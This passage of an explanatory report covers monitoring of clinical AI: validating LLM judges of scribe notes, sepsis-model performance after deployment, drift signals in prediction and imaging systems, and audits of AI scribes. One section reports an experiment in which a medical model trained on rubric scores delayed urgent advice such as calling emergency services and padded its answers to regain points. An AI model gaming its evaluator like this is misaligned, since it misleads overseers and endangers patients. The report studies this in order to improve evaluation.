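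Even so, a judge with low sensitivity can make human review much more productive. Suppose a clinic produces 10,000 notes, 100 of which have an omission, and clinicians have time to read 300. A random 300 would include about three of the faulty notes, while the pipeline would flag about 290 notes, including about 25 faulty ones. Clinicians also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, though they did about as well on omissions as on other errors.

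This gain depends on the judge keeping its low false-alarm rate, but the rate was higher on real scribe notes. On 174 notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error, the pipeline flagged 22.4% and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of those flags were probably correct, since the audit used a strict standard for confirming errors. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of notes with a confirmed omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate such a judge on its own notes.

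The results also depend on the model. The main experiment used one model family, with reasoning turned off for the eight designs. A Gemini judge showed the same gap between detecting added and missing content, but one of the ordinary designs caught about 20% of omissions with fewer than 4% false alarms.

### What the judge is told and shown

The instruction given to a judge can matter more than the system it is grading. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the audit of commercial scribes that supplied the real notes, first used a model to propose possible errors. The same model then reviewed 1,295 of these candidates, from 115 notes, under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject any candidate it could defensibly reject, and the lenient one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

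| Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The change affected some kinds of error far more than others. A panel of models applying the strict instruction confirmed 4.3% of candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading. After the change, the share confirmed was 88.5%. The choice of model also mattered a good deal, though less. Under the strict instruction, a model from another family confirmed 17.8% of candidates and found errors in 54.8% of notes.

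Neither instruction gives the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 important candidate errors that the strict panel had rejected and considered all of them genuine, which suggests the strict count is too low. But the clinicians accepted nearly everything they were shown, so this is weak evidence. In monitoring, an edit to the judge's prompt could be mistaken for an eightfold deterioration in the scribe.

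A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested six open-weight judges on 416 action records from clinical AI agents, each with a planted error. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct records. They were much better at telling faulty records from correct ones when they saw every step, including what the health record returned. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full health record caught 97% of the planted errors. The benchmark's original grader had accepted all 38 records in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

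### How agreement hides missed errors

AI judges can agree with clinicians on a graded scale and still pass unsafe answers. In a pilot on 51 queries to PANDA, a chatbot for paediatric protocols, Gershon, Ben-Shlomo and Yitzhaki found that judges' rubric grades correlated reasonably well with doctors' grades. Abou Mrad and colleagues report a larger evaluation led by Gershon, also of a paediatric decision-support system. The judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. This may be because the judges ranked answers sensibly but set the pass mark too low.

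The earlier constructed example of 100 notes shows how agreement can hide this. Abou Mrad and colleagues add two more judges, A and B, which each agree with clinicians on 95 notes. The table includes kappa and Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that researchers often use when one category is rare. Both are calculated here from the counts.

| Constructed case | Agreement | Unsafe notes caught | False alarms | Kappa | AC1 |
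|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe notes | 90% | 45 of 50 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 unsafe notes | 90% | 0 of 5 | 5 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 5 unsafe notes, judge A | 95% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 5 unsafe notes, judge B | 95% | 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Judge A never flags anything, but its AC1 is slightly higher than that of judge B, which catches every unsafe note. Kappa does distinguish them, but the number of unsafe notes caught is easier to interpret than either coefficient.

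Published agreement figures need the same caution. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.85) on AI answers to real patients' questions about surgery. Croxford and colleagues' judge had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with human evaluators, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can do well on structured tasks, but neither figure alone shows how many unsafe outputs the judge missed.

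Judges can also be more lenient or stricter than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges was stricter than clinicians, scoring clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average. Agreement can also depend on what is being judged. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* reports substantial agreement with physicians on safety but weak agreement on whether answers followed guidelines. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a standard correction from the literature to adjust its judge's scores.

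### When clinicians disagree

Sensitivity and specificity have a clear meaning only if clinicians can agree on the right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit by Misrai and colleagues of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to decide which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

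AI judges and clinicians can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In DeLucia and colleagues' study of answers to patients, judges and clinicians who agreed that an answer was incomplete rarely named the same omission. A judge that correctly flags an answer as incomplete but misidentifies what is missing would send the reviewer to look for the wrong fact.

Some disagreement between reviewers is error. In Afrasyab (2026), *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, one of three physicians labelled 87.8% of responses in one set unsafe, after labelling 5.8% unsafe in another. This physician gave near-identical reasons for 79 of 90 responses, and Afrasyab excluded the ratings from that set. A hospital with only one reviewer could not have compared these ratings with anyone else's.

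Clinicians can discuss their disagreements on a factual question and settle on one label. For questions of judgement, such as completeness, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement and reporting where the AI judge's rating falls within the range of clinicians' ratings. It may be defensible for a judge's ratings to match those of the most lenient of three clinicians, but the hospital should know if they do.

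In the paediatric evaluation, panels of judges built on different models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians.

### Validating a judge

Before testing a judge, the hospital should lock its configuration, meaning the model version, prompts, rubric, examples, settings and rule for combining scores. A supplier's update to the underlying model creates a new judge, even under the same product name. The hospital should also check whether irrelevant changes affect the scores. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes that changing the order or format of the material should shift scores by less than 5%, but calls this a starting point, not a validated standard.

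Several clinicians then rate the same cases blind, as they would for any indicator. The hospital should report results for each criterion separately, because a good score for tone can hide a bad one for missing instructions. It should set the required sensitivity and specificity before seeing any results.

A random sample may contain too few dangerous outputs to measure sensitivity. Afrasyab therefore assembled 72 responses from conditions likely to produce unsafe answers, such as cases with missing information. Afrasyab selected them without using the judges' verdicts, because choosing responses that a judge had flagged would have made that judge look more sensitive than it was. Even in this sample, most physicians considered only 6 of the 66 usable responses unsafe. A judge that caught all six could still have a true sensitivity as low as 61%.

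As with any automated check, the hospital also has to review a random sample of the cases the judge passed. If it reviews only cases where the judge is uncertain or several judges disagree, it will not find the errors that every judge confidently misses.

The same checks continue once the judge is in use. Having the judge re-score a fixed set of labelled notes shows whether it has changed, and having clinicians review new notes shows whether it still works on current patients. If its scores on the fixed set are stable but clinicians find more omissions in new notes that it passed, the scribe or the mix of patients has probably changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 did not use human experts to validate them, and the others used a median of three experts.

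### Choosing and training systems with judge scores

When a team uses a judge to choose between versions of a system, the errors the judge misses affect patients. Suppose a team compares two prompts for a scribe using a judge that catches 80% of invented statements and 10% of omissions, and raises no false alarms.

| | Notes with an invented statement | Notes with an omission | Notes flagged by the judge |
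|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Prompt B | 1% | 6% | 1.4% |

The team would choose prompt B, which triples the omissions and produces more faulty notes overall (7% against 5%, if no note has both faults). If the team kept generating variants and choosing the one with the best score, its prompts could drift further in the same direction even if the model was never retrained. Replacing experts with a judge can often change such choices. The *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Abou Mrad and colleagues) reports that replacing an expert panel with one open-weight judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of comparisons.

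Training on judge scores gives a model many more chances to exploit the judge's errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a medical model earned points for each rubric item it satisfied. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physician criteria not used in training. In an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges using a rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without one rated its answers less factually correct. Neither experiment measured harm to patients.

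A change that makes a model safer can also make it less useful. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told models to consider whether they had enough evidence. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one AI judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have overestimated the benefit and missed the drop in correct diagnoses.

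Some apparent improvements are due to chance. In the omission experiment, Fox and colleagues used an automated search to look for a better prompt for the fact-by-fact check. The winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones.

For these reasons, Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge that guided a change should not provide the only evidence for it. They recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases not used in development. The assessors should not have helped build the judge or choose the version, and should not know which system wrote which output. The team should set its acceptance criteria in advance and count harms separately. In the scribe example, this comparison would reveal the extra omissions under prompt B.

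The main objection to independent testing is that it needs clinicians, and teams use judges because clinicians are scarce. But a team needs the independent test only for the version it plans to release, not for every variant it tries. Abou Mrad and colleagues would also require more evidence for riskier changes. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout may be enough for a narrow change that is easy to reverse, while a broad, high-risk change would need testing in the clinic. It is still unknown whether judges can safely replace clinicians as a source of training labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues reviewed clinical models trained on judge scores and found none that had been compared prospectively with a matching model trained on clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge.

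## Hospital prediction and imaging systems observed after deployment

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a hospital AI system performing worse in use than its supplier reported. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

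### The Epic Sepsis Model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study from the University of Michigan, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays there. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 12% involved sepsis. These counts give an accuracy of 80%, lower than the 93% that a model would have scored by never raising an alert. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

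In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), study co-author Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that clinicians already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores calculated after clinicians had intervened. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis that matters less to patients.

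Results varied widely in later evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

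Those results describe the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model and can be tuned on each hospital's own records. Ninety-five healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The results below use thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

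| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than expected.

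The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit and had no blood count by then. Wong and colleagues left them out because the new version's scores are reliable in that hour only if a blood count is available. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The share of patients with no blood count after an hour would therefore be a useful operational signal for this model.

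Comparing the new version's AUROC with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the later study also included emergency patients who went home. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts, and 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Patients who go home rarely have sepsis and are easy to rank as low risk, so a hospital's AUROC would rise if it began scoring more of them, even if the model had not improved.

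The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same scores, it was 0.94 under the definition based on US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most researchers use, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. A hospital that switches definitions during monitoring could mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's AUROC every week for less than six months and found no drift. A longer study shows why that period may be too short and why AUROC alone may not be enough.

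### Four unchanged systems over two years

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds during that time. The table gives the results at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System and task | AUROC | Calibration slope | Label lag |
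|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In Systems A and B, calibration gave the earlier warning. AUROC and calibration slope are on different scales, so the change in each should be judged against its own margin of error. In System A's first six months, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82, which overlaps the interval at validation. The interval for slope was 0.82 to 0.94, below the 0.97 to 1.05 at validation. In System D, however, AUROC fell the most of the four systems and slope fell the least, so a hospital that monitored only calibration would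 have underestimated the problem.

A slope of 0.71 means the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. If it gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio is about five (10^0.71). How far a patient's stated risk is from the true risk depends on the risk level at which the model is still correct. The next table assumes this level is 9%, roughly the share of System A's patients who had the outcome.

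| Risk the model states | True risk at a slope of 0.88 | True risk at a slope of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 40% | 35% | 28% |
| 60% | 52% | 41% |

A ward team that reviews everyone with a stated risk above 40% would now be reviewing patients whose true risk is only 28%. Patients the model rates as very safe have about one and a half times their stated risk. System A's calibration intercept also fell from 0.02 to −0.36. On the usual definition, this means its stated risks had also become too high on average, so the true risks at the high end would be lower still.

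### Missing and late data as warning signs

Kopanitsa then examined what changed alongside calibration. Two operational signals are missingness, the share of a model's expected inputs that are unavailable when it runs, and latency, the delay before data reach it. Systems A and B increasingly ran without recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. A model that lacks the latest blood pressure reading has less evidence that a patient is getting worse.

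The coefficients below use a common scale for all the indicators. A more negative coefficient means that a rise in the indicator was associated with a larger fall in the calibration slope.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Data delay | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
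| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

In every system, calibration loss was more closely associated with missing inputs than with demographics. It was also clearly more closely associated with data delay than with demographics in all systems except System C. The pattern held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn and when the regression used other sets of variables. This is useful because a slow data feed, unlike patient demographics, is something a hospital can fix.

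These associations have several possible explanations. Each system contributed only 18 to 24 months of data, and two quantities that both worsen gradually will correlate even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allowed for a time trend, which reduces but does not remove this problem. A hospital becoming busier could also both delay data and change which patients get intensive care.

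Successful treatment could also have lowered both the slope and the intercept, because a correct alert can look false when staff prevent the outcome it predicted. The slope fell most in Systems A and B, which prompt staff to act. Kopanitsa did not model the effect of treatment, but the outcome rate in System A stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so prevention is less likely to explain most of the change.

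Kopanitsa reports that these signals changed before or alongside calibration, but gives no lead time in days and no false-alarm rate, so how much warning they provide is also unclear. The association with missing inputs was strongest in System A, where outcome labels arrive within three days and an early signal is least needed, and weaker in System C, where labels take up to eight weeks.

All four systems came from one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised them, so other researchers cannot check whether the same products decline elsewhere. The study did not measure harm to patients. Performance does not always decline over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs from several fields, but cautions that this figure does not predict how many medical tools will degrade.

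### Agreement among models that read the same scan

Imaging systems have fewer inputs that can go missing, since the main one is the image. Many are also commercial products whose internal workings hospitals cannot inspect. One way to monitor such a product is to have other models read the same scans and check whether their readings agree with the product's.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for software that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The monitor, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model, consists of five models with different designs, all trained on the same task. Each gives its own yes-or-no answer, and the monitor reports the percentage that agree with the commercial product. If the product finds a bleed and no more than two of the five models agree, the monitor advises the radiologist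 to trust the result less. If the product finds no bleed, the monitor gives that advice only when all five disagree.

In a test on 2,919 stored scans, all five of the monitor's models agreed with the product on 1,617 scans, and the product was right on 91% of these. On the other 1,302, where at least one model disagreed, the product was right only 65% of the time. Agreement therefore makes a correct answer more likely but does not guarantee it. All five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors (23%), which mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. As with the language models that voted on radiology questions, models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes.

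Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on how common bleeds are. The gains below are relative to the product's own accuracy and assume the radiologist corrects every error the monitor flags. A false alarm is a warning about a correct answer.

| Product's answer | Share of patients with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% |
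| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, many of the product's positive answers are wrong, so checking the doubtful ones helps a lot. Its negative answers are already 98% correct, so checking them can add little. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), concludes that false alarms about negative answers often outweigh the improvement in such settings.

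That conclusion treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. In the last row, 1,000 scans would produce about 14 false alarms and reveal about four missed bleeds. A hospital that considers a missed bleed more than four times as bad as an unnecessary second look would still want the warnings.

No radiologist used the monitor during the test, so the gains are upper limits. The monitor needs no labels once it is running, but the team trained it on 18,370 labelled scans. The benefit of adding training scans levelled off only at around 10,000. The monitor's performance also differed by patients' sex, age and race. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking average agreement over time as a sign of drift, but they have not tested this.

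### Shifts in what a system predicts

A hospital can also watch the product's own answers. If a chest X-ray tool usually finds pneumonia in 10% of patients and the share rises to 20%, either the patients or the tool's behaviour has changed. One common measure of such a change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of predictions, P and Q:

divergence = ½ Σ P × ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × ln(Q/M)

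Here P and Q are the shares of predictions in each category, M is the average of the two, and the sum runs over all categories. The result is 0 when the two sets match and 0.69 when they have no categories in common.

Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, applied this measure to three commercial chest X-ray models, using 3,993 images from one clinic. They work for a company that sells AI monitoring. For the main model, the month-to-month divergence was between 0.05 and 0.11 until May 2020. In June 2020, as the first wave of COVID-19 began, it jumped to 0.435, and the other two models showed similar jumps.

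The measure clearly registered the pandemic but, as in the earlier outbreak example, could not show whether the models had become less accurate. Venugopal and colleagues did not compare the predictions with true diagnoses.

They also measured the divergence between models, with equally ambiguous results. In June 2020 the main model's divergence from one of the others rose from 0.112 to 0.272, while its divergence from the third fell from 0.515 to 0.173. The researchers suspect that the third model had been predicting too many infections and only appeared to improve when infections became common. Two models can therefore agree more closely because the patient population has changed in a way that happens to fit the worse model's predictions.

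Venugopal and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 20% before an alarm, but this can miss large changes. If a tool gives only yes-or-no answers and its positive share doubles from 10% to 20%, the divergence is only 0.01. Random variation in small samples, by contrast, raises the measured divergence. The main model's highest divergence before the pandemic came in May, the month with the fewest images (352).

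A count of alerts is a simpler version of the same indicator. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) notes that a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care. The increase was a problem whatever its cause, because staff had to respond to the alerts.

### Combined scores and the FAMOS simulation

Some monitors combine several signals into one drift score. CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-ray systems, uses three signals: the technical details stored with each image (such as scanner settings), a compressed numerical description of the image, and the AI's predicted probabilities. For each signal, it compares the data in a moving time window with a reference set. It then puts the differences on a common scale and merges them.

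A single combined score is easy to chart and may reveal several small changes that happen together, but it can also dilute one large change. If a monitor averages ten signals and a new scanner moves one of them by five standard deviations while the rest stay the same, the average moves by only half a standard deviation. Staff also need the separate signals to find out why the combined score rose, so a hospital should keep them.

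Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) kept three signals separate in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They tested their service at two UK hospital groups by running stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products as if the products were in use. The service is federated, so images stay at each hospital and only summary results go to a central dashboard. A result appeared there about 20 seconds after an image arrived. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

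For the input signal, the service turned each X-ray into a list of numbers and measured how far it lay from the average image. It flagged 78 of 898 images at the first site, and 66 of those had a visible explanation such as poor positioning, a medical device or an artefact. That is a good hit rate for finding unusual images, but the threshold is set so that the service flags a little under 10% of images whatever their quality, so the number of flags does not show whether quality was good or bad. The researchers did not check whether the AI products made more errors on the flagged images.

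For the prediction signal, the service ran CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, on each finding the products could report. Four findings triggered alarms, including a rise in reports of a mass in the centre of the chest. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. Eighty charts on stable products would produce four false alarms on average, so the four observed alarms may be due to chance.

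The third signal was how often human readers accepted the AI's output. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 images each, in ten sessions over three months. Acceptance stayed level at the first site. At the second, it rose by the equivalent of an increase from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The readers there were trainee radiologists reviewing images alongside their clinical duties, while those at the first site were experienced radiographers with dedicated time. Rising acceptance could mean that readers had stopped checking carefully, or that they had learned when the AI was reliable. The study had no correct diagnoses for comparison, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

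Luis and colleagues could compare only one signal, acceptance, between sites because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the team tried to extract the second site's data too late. A hospital that investigates an incident several months later would have the same problem. Before switching a system on, it should therefore decide how long to keep the monitoring data.

### When no radiologist reads the image

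All of these imaging signals are used alongside a radiologist's own reading of the scan. Some suppliers want to remove that check for images the AI classifies as normal. Oxipit, a medical imaging company, has European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. In the UK, radiation regulations still require a person to sign off every report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Autonomous reporting is attractive because it could reduce the workload, as about 330,000 X-rays in the UK have been waiting more than 30 days for a report.

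When an AI reports images without a radiologist, hospitals cannot find its errors in the usual way, by comparing its answers with a radiologist's. Clinicians may eventually report a missed cancer, but Nash and colleagues expect such reports to be too rare to rely on. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the images that the AI reported as normal.

They give no figures for how many images this would take. Suppose the AI reports 3,000 X-rays a month as normal, 1% of them are abnormal, and radiologists re-read 5%. They would read 150 images and expect to find one or two of the 30 errors. In about one month in five they would find none. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the CUSUM chart described earlier, with a limit of 4, would need about 770 re-read images to detect the change. That would take five months, during which some 300 abnormal X-rays would be reported as normal, twice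 as many as before. Re-reading 20% of the images would cut the delay to between five and six weeks, but radiologists would lose a fifth of the time the AI saves them.

A hospital could improve on this by also re-reading images that carry a warning sign, such as poor positioning or disagreement from a second model, though it would have to analyse these separately from the random sample. Radiologists should not know which images are re-reads. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some random normal images so that they stay practised at recognising a normal chest. Mixing the re-reads into ordinary reading lists would conceal them and also provide this practice.

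The audit also needs a definition of normal, and radiologists do not agree on one. Signs of old lung disease may be unremarkable in an elderly patient but worrying in a young one. If reviewers count every minor variation as an error, the error rate will be high and will be a poor measure of missed cancers. The audit will also miss some errors. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but a re-reader who sees only the image would agree with the AI.

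### How the signals compare

The signals differ in how soon they can give a warning, what labels they need, and how much is known about their false alarms.

| Signal | Earliest warning | Labels needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | As soon as the system runs | None | Not measured by Kopanitsa |
| Unusual images | Within a minute | None | 12 of 78 flagged images had no visible fault |
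| Shift in predictions | Days to a month, depending on volume | None | Not measured; a real outbreak also triggers it |
| Agreement among models | While the radiologist reads the scan | None in use, thousands for training | 0.14–1.4% for brain bleeds |
| Calibration | After the label lag, 1 day to 8 weeks in Kopanitsa's systems, plus time to collect cases | Outcomes matched to predictions | The hospital can set the rate |
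| Random re-reading | Often months | A radiologist's reading of each sampled image | The hospital can set the rate |

The quick signals show that something has changed, and the slow ones show whether performance has suffered. Agreement among models comes closest to doing both, because it concerns individual answers, and Fang and colleagues checked it against correct diagnoses. It is also the most expensive to set up.

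### Does a change in inputs predict harm?

Researchers disagree on how much a hospital should worry when only the inputs have changed. Kopanitsa recommends acting on missing and late data before outcome labels arrive. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026), a review, argues that even a large shift can be harmless, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision threshold. For example, if a clinic starts to see many more young patients whose risk is far below the threshold, the inputs change a lot but few decisions do. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* adds that most research on detecting shifts does not measure their effect on performance.

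However, the pathology review describes a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in which monitoring without labels detected harmful shifts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model that the researchers updated whenever the monitor raised an alarm outperformed one that they left unchanged.

The causes of drift are disputed too. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* names changes in patients' characteristics and in how common the outcome is as the two main causes, while Kopanitsa found that demographics hardly mattered. This may be partly because Kopanitsa's patients changed so little, with the outcome rate in each of the four systems varying by no more than 0.6 percentage points. A study of a stable population cannot show what happens when a pandemic changes who comes to hospital. The kind of change also matters, since a missing blood test always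 takes information away from the model, while a change in average age may not affect the model's performance.

The disagreement matters because the wrong correction can do damage. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that recalibrating a model can make its calibration worse if staff mistake a change in the images for a change in how common the disease is. The review therefore treats retraining as an option to consider once staff have found the cause. When more inputs go missing, a hospital can repair the data feed immediately, since that carries little risk. It can then collect outcomes for patients from the affected weeks and check whether calibration changed. After several episodes, it would know how often a rise in missing data coincided with worse predictions in its own wards.

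## AI scribes and record assistants audited in use

A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happens to the patient. Clinical text has no such outcome to check against, so auditors compare it with its source. They compare an AI scribe's text with the visit, and a record assistant's summaries of a patient's record, or answers to questions about it, with the record itself.

Four behaviours account for most of the risk. A system can invent content. *Beyond human ears* gives the example of scribes documenting examinations that never took place. A system can omit content, such as a symptom the patient discussed. It can attribute one person's illness to another. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describe drafts that gave the patient a spouse's transplant status, or included talk about another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse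 had come into the room. Finally, a record assistant can make a claim that the record does not support, such as giving a laboratory value as 5.0 when the recorded value is 3.5.

### An early audit by the notes' own authors

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 clinic notes. The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts (4.7%) for four types of error and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent harm if uncorrected).

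| Error type | Definition | Drafts affected | Rated 1–3 | Rated 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | Information the physician would have included without the AI | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Real information from the visit, recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
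| Bias | Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

The 23 errors rated 4 or 5 were in 19 drafts (5.3%). One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious (22% against 11%). Both figures are based on fewer than ten cases.

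These rates leave out errors rated 0, because the results group them with drafts that had no error. In one example rated 0, the scribe added advice on substance abuse that the physician had never given. The true share of drafts with invented content was therefore higher than 11.5%.

The pilot's overall quality score also hides serious errors. Each error type contributes 1 − 0.2 × severity, and the four results add up to a score between 0 and 4. A draft whose only fault is an omission rated 5 still scores 3. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, although 19 contained a serious error.

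The ratings also depend on each physician's judgement. One physician gave a 2 to a draft that recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, while a draft that failed to mention a CT scan received a 5. No second reviewer rated the same drafts.

### What later audits found

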